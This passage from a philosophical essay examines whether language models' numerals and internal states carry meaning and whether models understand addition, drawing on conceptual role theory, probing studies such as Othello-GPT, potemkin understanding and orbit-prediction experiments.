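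The example of the bat shows that something about the speaker has to select the meaning, but it is less clear that this must be a full-blown intention. A model writing about caves is presumably in a different internal state from one writing about cricket, and researchers could test whether that state determines how it goes on, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that selecting a meaning isn't the same as meaning it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, supports them with the case of someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copied text may well be about a pharaoh, even though the copyist has said nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, because their claim concerns a model's words and leaves open whether the model itself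 refers to anything.

### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the octopus argument on different grounds. Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on reference, but "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine can exist. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems secondary. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be too small to see, or exist only online. People can recognise a kind of stamp they have never considered because they know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

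A model can learn such relations from text, because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They regard reference as one optional part of a concept's role. On their view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people had part of the concept of water before anyone knew it was H₂O.

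The philosopher Ned Block did much to develop conceptual role theory but had reservations about it, which Millière and Buckner describe. He wondered whether a concept's role *is* its content or only helps determine it. If every relation counts, changing one belief about stamps slightly changes the meaning of every connected word, so hardly any two people mean the same thing by "letter". Block's own version also required concepts to link what a creature senses to what it does, and a text-only model doesn't sense or act in the ordinary way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that people's conceptual roles rest on bodily experience and shared norms, so a model learns only "shadows" of meaningful use.

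Coelho Mollo and Millière make the more basic objection that relations among concepts don't by themselves connect the concepts to our world. This is much like the worry about Rapaport's syntactic semantics. Piantadosi and Hill can partly answer by pointing to where the relations came from, but then they are relying on history as well as on roles.

### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own theory concerns a model's internal states. They hold that a state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information.

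The first requirement is fairly easy to meet, because information about a thing can be passed on indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model also gets its information from what people have said or written, and passes it on to others.

The second requirement explains how a state can be wrong. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, then it misrepresents a bee. If it stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. The difficulty for a language model is that training to predict text seems to select states for predicting words, not for tracking flies or anything else outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière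 think later training solves this problem, because when human raters reward a model for true answers, its success depends on how the world is.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) uses an example to distinguish predicting text from being right about the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news is slow to spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is right about what people are likely to write but wrong about Poland. Training on text alone would never penalize this mistake, whereas training that rewards true answers could.

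It would do so only if the raters had heard the news. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that training on human ratings makes a model's states represent what people *believe*. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly argues that a model's connection with the world comes from its raters. The objection seems too strong. A child whose teacher hadn't heard about Kraków would also learn to say "Warsaw", and we would say the child was wrong about Poland, rather than right about what the teacher believed. But children can also find things out for themselves, while a text-only model depends entirely on other people.

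Theories that rely on history face a further problem, which the philosopher Donald Davidson raised with his story of Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into being by chance. Swampman would behave just like the original, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that on a strictly evolutionary theory none of his internal states would be about anything, because he has no past. The addition circuits that Rivadeneira Quintero's AI agent wrote directly into two language models are a little like Swampman, because they had never been trained on a sum. They aren't a pure case if an AI agent can give them a purpose. Still, it would be odd if weights produced by training represented numbers but identical weights written by an agent represented nothing.

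### Testing for a representation

Millière and Buckner explain three tests that these theories suggest for whether an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. The best-known case that meets the first two tests is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3".

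In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves gives the squares where players placed discs but not the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times. Nobody told the model the rules or that there was a board, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

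**Information.** Li and colleagues trained probes to say from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best ones were wrong only 1.7% of the time, according to Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

Researchers then changed the activations so that one square appeared to have the other colour. The model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though the moves it had been given did not lead to that position. It evidently uses this record of the board to predict the next move.

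The standard for **error** has to come from the theory of functions. Training kept the model's record of the board because matching the real board helped the model predict legal moves, so a record that doesn't match is a mistake. Millière and Buckner use grammar to show how to check whether such a mistake causes a wrong output. If a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, researchers can check whether a probe reads its internal state as "plural", and then whether changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb. The equivalent for Othello would be to take an illegal move, check whether it would have been legal on the board the model had recorded, and then see whether correcting the record corrects the move.

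Later researchers found that Othello-GPT has no single consistent method for working out the board. Like the models that add by combining partial rules, it uses many separate, local rules, some of which conflict, but their combined effect is usually right. This counts against the idea that the model has grasped Othello as one system. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the model keeps a record of the board, because a record can be accurate and useful even if many different methods produced it. There is also no evidence that the model uses this record to plan by playing out future moves.

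Othello is an unusually favourable case because its whole world consists of 64 squares and a few rules. The evidence about ordinary language models and the real world is harder to interpret. Models trained on text arrange colour words in roughly the way that people see the colours, with similar colours close together. But Williams points out that people also use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the arrangement may reflect how the words are used rather than the colours. Such matches are easy to find and can be coincidental. Distances between the states of a frog's neurons might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies. To establish that a model represents colours, researchers would have to show that it succeeds at some task *because* its arrangement matches the colours themselves.

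### What "seven" could mean

The octopus's problem was that it had never seen a coconut, but nobody has seen the number seven either. People see seven apples, or the numeral 7, but the number has no colour or location and never touches anything. Numbers are therefore a problem for any theory that grounds the meaning of words in contact with things. The history of the word "seven" would lead back to people counting and calculating, never to someone pointing at the number. So a model may inherit the meaning of "seven" from other speakers, but this doesn't explain what they mean by it. Philosophers of mathematics have proposed several explanations.

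On one view, a number is just a place in a structure. To be seven is to come after six and before eight, to be the sum of three and four, and so on. In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in different ways. In one standard version the number three has three members, and in another it has only one. Arithmetic comes out the same either way, which suggests that only the relations between numbers matter.

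This is conceptual role theory applied to numbers, and it suits text-trained models well. Piantadosi and Hill describe how a network could acquire a structure by *Church encoding*, in which its internal states combine in the same way as the things they stand for. Networks that add by rotation do this, since a turn of seven steps followed by a turn of five is a turn of twelve.

Arithmetic also gives an exact version of the worry that relations alone can't determine what symbols are about. Suppose that every numeral secretly stood for twice the usual number. The sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed would then have a different meaning but would still be true:

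36 + 59 = 95 would mean 72 + 118 = 190

The same goes for every other correct sum, so a system that learned only from sums would have no evidence about which reading was right. Multiplication doesn't settle the matter either. If each numeral stood for its double, 3 × 4 = 12 would mean 6 × 8 = 24, which is false unless "×" also meant "multiply and then halve". A defender of the structural view can reply that these aren't two different meanings. The even numbers, with multiplication redefined this way, have exactly the same structure as the whole numbers, and on this view being seven is just being seventh after zero in such a structure.

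That reply assumes that the system has the whole structure, and some networks don't. Nanda and colleagues' small network learned only addition modulo 113. Doubling all its numbers, modulo 113, rearranges them and leaves every sum correct, so nothing in the task distinguishes 7 from 14. The task also doesn't include the fact that 7 is less than 14, because numbers on a circle have no order of size. A language model has much more information for telling numbers apart, because it also learns to multiply and to compare sizes, and Llama's method of adding works for months and hours as well as for plain numbers.

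Others think the structural view leaves out what numbers are for, which is counting. The logician Gottlob Frege based his account of number on pairing things off. There are seven apples in a bowl if one can pair them with the words from "one" to "seven" with nothing left over. This would rule out the doubled reading, in which "seven" means fourteen, because a week doesn't have fourteen days.

A text-only model has no apples to count, but it directly receives other countable things, such as the words in a prompt, the lines of a poem and the items in a list, and it can be right or wrong about how many there are. Similarly, the octopus could never learn from the cable what a coconut is, but if one islander promised to send three short signals and then sent them, it would have an actual example of three. Number words are therefore better grounded for a text-only system than nearly any other words.

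In practice, models have often been poor at counting. GPT-4's uneven letter counts suggest that it wasn't matching letters with numbers one by one. It also received most text as tokens of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. But a model that writes a running count next to each item is doing the kind of pairing that Frege's account requires.

**Use in proofs.** A third view is that knowing what "seven" means consists in being able to reason with it according to the rules of arithmetic. Peano, whom Luke got wrong, is famous for stating such rules. Every number n has a successor S(n), the next number, and two rules define addition:

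a + 0 = a
a + S(b) = S(a + b)

From these one can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Since 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0):

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

On this view, the rules are enough to give a word its meaning, without apples or a language community. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that something like this holds for logical words. How "and" behaves in reasoning fully captures its meaning, so a model that has learned this behaviour has its whole meaning. If number words are similar, a model that can prove theorems about whole numbers has their meaning as fully as a mathematician does. However, Lean's checker follows the same rules, and few people would say that it knows what seven is. A supporter of this view could answer that the rules give the numeral its meaning, but that knowing the meaning takes more, such as seeing when a rule is useful.

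Arithmetic also avoids the Kraków problem. Raters would pass on any false belief they held about Poland, but a program can check a sum without relying on anyone's beliefs. When developers reward a model for answers that such a program marks correct, training selects internal states for getting the sum right, even where most people would get it wrong. So if training can make a state be about anything beyond text, numbers are among the most likely candidates.

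Those states may still represent things that don't match human concepts. In a 2026 blog post revisiting their argument, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a model represents could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training is so unlike a human life. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 may be a mild example. The feature has a clear function in tables and citations as well as in sums, but no language has a word for what it represents.

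### Pictures and robots

Many current models take in images as well as text, so they can pick out a coconut, which the octopus couldn't do, and count the apples in a photograph. This is a large change for anyone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think sensory input matters less than it seems. Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory representations, but they object that this connects one kind of representation to another and leaves open how either connects to the world. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does throughout life. A network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds would link "coconut" to the look, weight and taste of coconuts, but it would still have learned only to continue recordings. CLIP, a simpler and real example, learned to match pictures with captions. They consider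 it a worse candidate for representing the world than a text-only model trained to give true answers, because nothing in CLIP's training rewarded it for being right about the world. That is hard to accept without qualification, since a picture of two dogs and the caption "two dogs" normally go together because two dogs were there.

A robot body doesn't automatically connect a model's words to the world either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moves the robot. The language model's weights stay the same whether or not the apple arrives, so its words are no better connected to apples than before. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train a single model on images, language and movement together. Some of its internal states survive training because they help the robot succeed, and success depends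 on whether the apple arrives, not on a rater's opinion. If such a robot learns to fetch seven apples, its "seven" has to match the number of apples in the basket. Cojocariu would probably still not be satisfied, because he thinks living things achieve grounding by dealing with a world that matters to them. But it is hard to see why a robot would need to care about apples for its "seven" to mean seven.

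## What understanding would require, and what the mechanisms satisfy

A child can use the word "seven" correctly before learning to add, so a model's numerals could have meanings even if the model doesn't understand addition. At least five accounts of understanding differ on what else the model would need, and each gives a condition that can apply to both people and machines.

### Five conditions

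On the least demanding account, understanding addition just means getting sums right, including new ones. Testing a system for this requires sums whose answers it cannot have stored.

A stricter account requires knowing why the procedure works. Carrying works because ten units make one ten:

36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 90 + 5

Someone who knows this can adapt the method. To add 2 hours 36 minutes and 1 hour 59 minutes, they add the minutes to get 95, exchange 60 of them for an hour, and answer 4 hours 35 minutes. Someone who has learned only to carry at ten may well treat the times as 236 and 159 and answer 3 hours 95 minutes.

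Other philosophers, such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, connect understanding with unification, which means replacing many separate facts with a few principles. For example, a table of every sum of two eight-digit numbers would need about 10¹⁶ entries, while column addition needs only 200, one for each combination of two digits and a possible carry.

Understanding might instead require responding to reasons. Someone who understands a sum changes their answer when a friend points out a missed carry, but keeps it when the friend's objection is bad. A test has to include both good and bad objections, because a person who gives in to every objection would pass a test that had only good ones.

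Finally, understanding may require consciousness. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote the physicist Roger Penrose as saying that understanding, in the normal use of the word, requires some awareness. No agreed test exists for awareness in a machine.

### Four ways of adding

These conditions lead to different verdicts on four simple cases. The first is a lookup table that lists all sums of two numbers up to 99. The second is a calculator with circuits that carry. The third is a set of heuristics that combines a rough estimate with a separate last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and we can suppose that the estimate is good enough only for totals up to 200. The fourth is a schoolchild who carries correctly but doesn't know why carrying works.

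| Condition | Lookup table | Pocket calculator | Heuristics | Schoolchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets new sums right | No | Yes | Up to 200 | Yes |
| Knows why the method works | No | No | No | No |
| Has one compact principle | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Responds to reasons | No | No | No | Partly |
| Grasps it consciously | No | No | Depends who uses them | Only the steps |

The calculator does as well as the child at getting new sums right and using a compact principle. Hardly anyone would say that it understands addition, so meeting both conditions is probably not enough for understanding.

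The lookup table fails on new sums only because it is small. A table with all 10¹⁶ entries would match an eight-digit calculator on every sum, because no sum of that length would be new to it. Ned Block imagined a machine, known as "Blockhead", that holds conversations this way, by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like Blockhead, because they produce new text and can memorise only so much. To hold the full addition table, Llama 3 8B would have to store over a million entries in each of its weights.

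The child is conscious of every step but doesn't know why carrying works, so being aware of a procedure is not the same as understanding it. The child also responds only partly to reasons. The child would correct a missed carry if a teacher pointed it out, but would have no grounds to object if the teacher wrongly said to carry only when a column adds up to *more* than ten.

Knowing why the method works seems closest to what people usually mean by understanding addition, because it separates this child from a bookkeeper who uses the same method. A bookkeeper who estimates totals at a glance still understands them, so using heuristics doesn't count against understanding. Understanding depends on whether someone can also explain the method and adapt it.

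Language models adapt addition to some extent. Llama-3.1-8B used its ordinary addition for questions about months, although it often failed to convert large totals. A system could do such conversions without knowing why they work, so a better test would use a unit absent from the model's training data, such as an invented currency in which 7 pips make a crown.

### Signs of understanding inside a model

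In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding in a model's mechanisms as well as its answers. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three grades of it.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024 researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the discs on its board. Principled understanding finds a rule behind the facts. The main example is the small network that first memorised sums and then learned to add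 by rotation.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network functionally meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true trigonometric identities, replaces thousands of facts with one procedure and gets unseen sums right. But a calculator also relies on true principles of arithmetic and gets unseen sums right. They could reply that the network, unlike the calculator, discovered its procedure during training, but it's hard to see why that should affect what the finished network understands, since someone could copy its weights into a second network that had discovered nothing. The network also cannot use its principle for anything except the kind of sum it was trained on. "Principled understanding" therefore seems a good name for having a compact principle, but having one falls short of knowing why it works.

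They make a stronger case when they describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model may hold a general circuit, a memorised answer and several shallow shortcuts for the same task, and run them in parallel. They cite Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory but left logical reasoning largely intact.

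Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible can override it. As a result, a model more readily accepts the argument "all apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid argument with absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model relies on principles or on many shortcuts, and that we should trust it less than a mind that seeks a few unifying explanations.

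People use shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override them. Some people sometimes can, but most of the people given the card puzzle about vowels and even numbers got it wrong. The difference between people and models here is probably one of degree, and measuring it would require testing both.

They also distinguish understanding that a model acquires in training from the ability to discover a new principle while answering. In 2025 they thought models were weak at the second, and cited the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. Models have since become much better at this. In ARC Prize's results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of the test. A model could reach that score and still contain the motley mix, since we can't tell from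 the score how it found the rules.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

When GPT-4o was asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to question what we can learn about models from exams.

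An exam with only a few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no human who misunderstands the concept would answer them all correctly. A model that passes the keystone but still misapplies the concept has "potemkin" understanding, named after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built.

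The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, treating a correct definition as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed to produce an example of it or to edit one 40% of the time at each task. The study also reports a failure rate of 0.55 for judging whether something was an example, but 1 on this scale means guessing, so the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases.

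Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while o3-mini, an early model trained to reason in writing, did so in only about 1.5%. But in an automated test where models wrote, answered and graded their own questions, o3-mini got about a third of the grades wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this result a lower bound on misunderstanding, which holds only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding rather than a slip. The gap between o3-mini's two results makes that doubtful.

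A more serious objection is that the main results include no measured scores for people. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it, and give examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. The rhyme is a convincing example. But many students who can define a Shakespearean sonnet can't write one in good iambic pentameter, so some failures to produce examples may reflect the difficulty of the task. The classification finding is harder to explain this way.

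Later work suggests that the gap depends on what the model has to do. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out words that fit or includes words that don't. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion weights, their judging scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and their listing scores from 0.26 to 0.48. The same models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a program instead.

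The models evidently had the rule and could state it exactly, but applied it badly when they had to produce the whole list at once. Written reasoning nearly closed GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing, from 0.259 to 0.008. It helped less with writing tests for computer programs, where there was no compact rule to restate. On that task, an Opus model's gap shrank from 0.274 to 0.096, and GPT-5.1 didn't improve.

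A similar gap appears when models reason about other people's beliefs. A model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, then wrongly predict that she will put it back on the shelf. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that models did between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points worse on such applied questions than on direct ones in the SimpleToM test, and that part of the gap was recoverable. Neither of these studies repeats Mancoridis and colleagues' test, so they don't show how a current model would do on sonnets and game theory. But they suggest that models can have knowledge and fail to apply it, particularly when they answer without working through the problem first.

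### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the gravitational force that produces them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

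They then trained it briefly to output forces, using a small share of the true values for our solar system. A network that already used Newton's law to predict orbits should have needed few examples, but the forces this one predicted were inaccurate. They trained it further on forces in thousands of other systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

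For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers every time. This shows that the test is fair, but also that a system can pass it without a principle of gravity. The program only looked up the two most similar cases in a list of examples described in the right terms. So the transformer's failure is good evidence that it didn't organise orbits by mass and distance, but passing would not have shown that it understood gravity.

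The researchers found something similar in Othello. When they trained models further to output the whole board, the models often produced boards that had errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to track as much of the board as they needed to predict moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no information at the start that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It never learned the accurate map of space it would need to work out distances. Liu and colleagues gave their network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up.

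They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough in Newton's theory, if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. To predict the curve, the network has to work out the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network given two positions resembled Newton, because a probe could recover the force from its activity almost perfectly. A network given 100 positions was more like Kepler, because a probe recovered the force less well but recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

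Kepler's approach gave better predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has learned Kepler's approach or Newton's. The result also weakens the claim that transformers cannot find the force. However, Liu and colleagues gave the network a strong hint by restricting it to two positions because Newton's theory needs two. Their probes show that the force is present in the network's activity but don't establish that the network uses it.

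Kepler's ellipse is a compact principle too, and he surely understood something about orbits, but he lacked a principle that would also explain falling apples and tides. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of question one principle can be used to answer.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on general language models, whose training data mentions Newton's law many times. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, described only as "outcomes", and asked for the rest. Anyone who recognised the pattern could do this with a calculator. In the sample prompt, one outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ at a squared distance of 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at the last position, 657, gives 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models could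 surely have stated the law if asked, so this looks like another failure to apply a known principle. They date from 2025, and current models may well recognise the pattern.

### Whether performance settles the matter

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring what machines can think. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by different mechanisms from ours, and that researchers should adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain their answers, so psychologists have to vary the task and rule out other ways of succeeding.

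One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics, answering sums by tapping a hoof. He was usually right, but only when he could see someone who knew the answer, because he was reacting to small movements people made as he reached the right number. Asking him more sums under the same conditions would never have revealed this.

The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas takes the other side. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote his argument that it is unclear how we would tell "real understanding" from "fake understanding", and that until we can, we should "retire the idea" of the fake kind. But people could tell with Clever Hans, who failed when they asked him questions to which nobody present knew the answer. This was a test of performance, so Mitchell and Agüera y Arcas disagree less than it seems. A performance test can show whether a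 system has an ability if it rules out other explanations, but it can't show whether understanding requires consciousness. Agüera y Arcas has a point there, since no one has proposed a test that would separate conscious from unconscious understanding.

Researchers can control everything a language model learns from, which they can't do with a horse. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models saw only sentences with the verb right next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form when many words came between the two, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". A rule such as "match the nearest noun" would fit all the training sentences but fail this test.

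The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against comparing current models with Clever Hans. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until Alpöge and Claude found one in November, so nobody could have cued the model with the answer. But such results are weak evidence of how a model will do on a different task. A mathematician who proves a famous theorem can certainly count the letters in a list, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a model. Mitchell's case for better tests is therefore strongest for ordinary tasks, where people assume competence they haven't checked.

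### What depends on the difference

Whether a model uses rules or intuition affects which mistakes to expect. A system that follows an exact rule and sometimes slips should fail more often on longer problems, at unpredictable places. A system with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. One that combines learned cues should fail where the cues conflict, as in comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, or where a case is close to a boundary, as when a column of digits sums to 9 or 10. It may also fail on a problem that only resembles a famous one, such as a well-known riddle with the trick removed.

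Asking a model the same question again is a useful check only if its errors are random. If a model slips at random on 2% of sums, two separate attempts will both be wrong only once in 2,500 sums. If it has a wrong rule, it will give the same wrong answer twice, and the agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is. Rewording the question or asking a different kind of model is a better check for such errors, though models with similar training may share them.

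A good record justifies trust only on similar problems, and only limited trust even there. In the test of current models on long addition, each model got all 60 sums of up to 100 digits right, but a model that was wrong 5% of the time would still get all 60 right about once in 20 attempts. Knowing the mechanism can justify much more trust. For the small model that read one column at a time, someone could check every possible picture, but no one can do this for a large language model. A user can therefore reasonably leave an answer unchecked when the model has a long record on very similar problems and a mistake would do little harm.

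Often an answer can be checked quickly. For addition, one can compare remainders after division by 9. The numbers 36 and 59 leave remainders of 0 and 5, so their sum should leave 5, as 95 does. A single missed carry always changes the remainder. Missing the carry here gives 85, which leaves 4. Lean checks proofs, far more thoroughly than remainders check sums. When a quick check exists, it matters much less how the model found its answer. The difference between rules and intuition matters most for advice, diagnosis and other judgments that nobody can verify quickly.

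If the steps in a model's explanation are correct, they support its answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. But they are weaker evidence that the model can handle the next case than they would be from a person, because models often misapplied concepts they had just defined. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that, where a compact rule exists, asking the model to write the rule as a program and then run it can help.

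None of this shows whether a model experiences anything. "Intuition" can suggest a feeling that something is true, but combining a rough estimate with a last digit doesn't require any feeling, and a person can be conscious while following written instructions. If a being's moral status depends on whether it can suffer or enjoy things, as many philosophers think, then finding rules instead of heuristics inside a model wouldn't change its status. Finding that the model understands addition wouldn't change it either, since people have duties to newborn babies, who don't understand addition.
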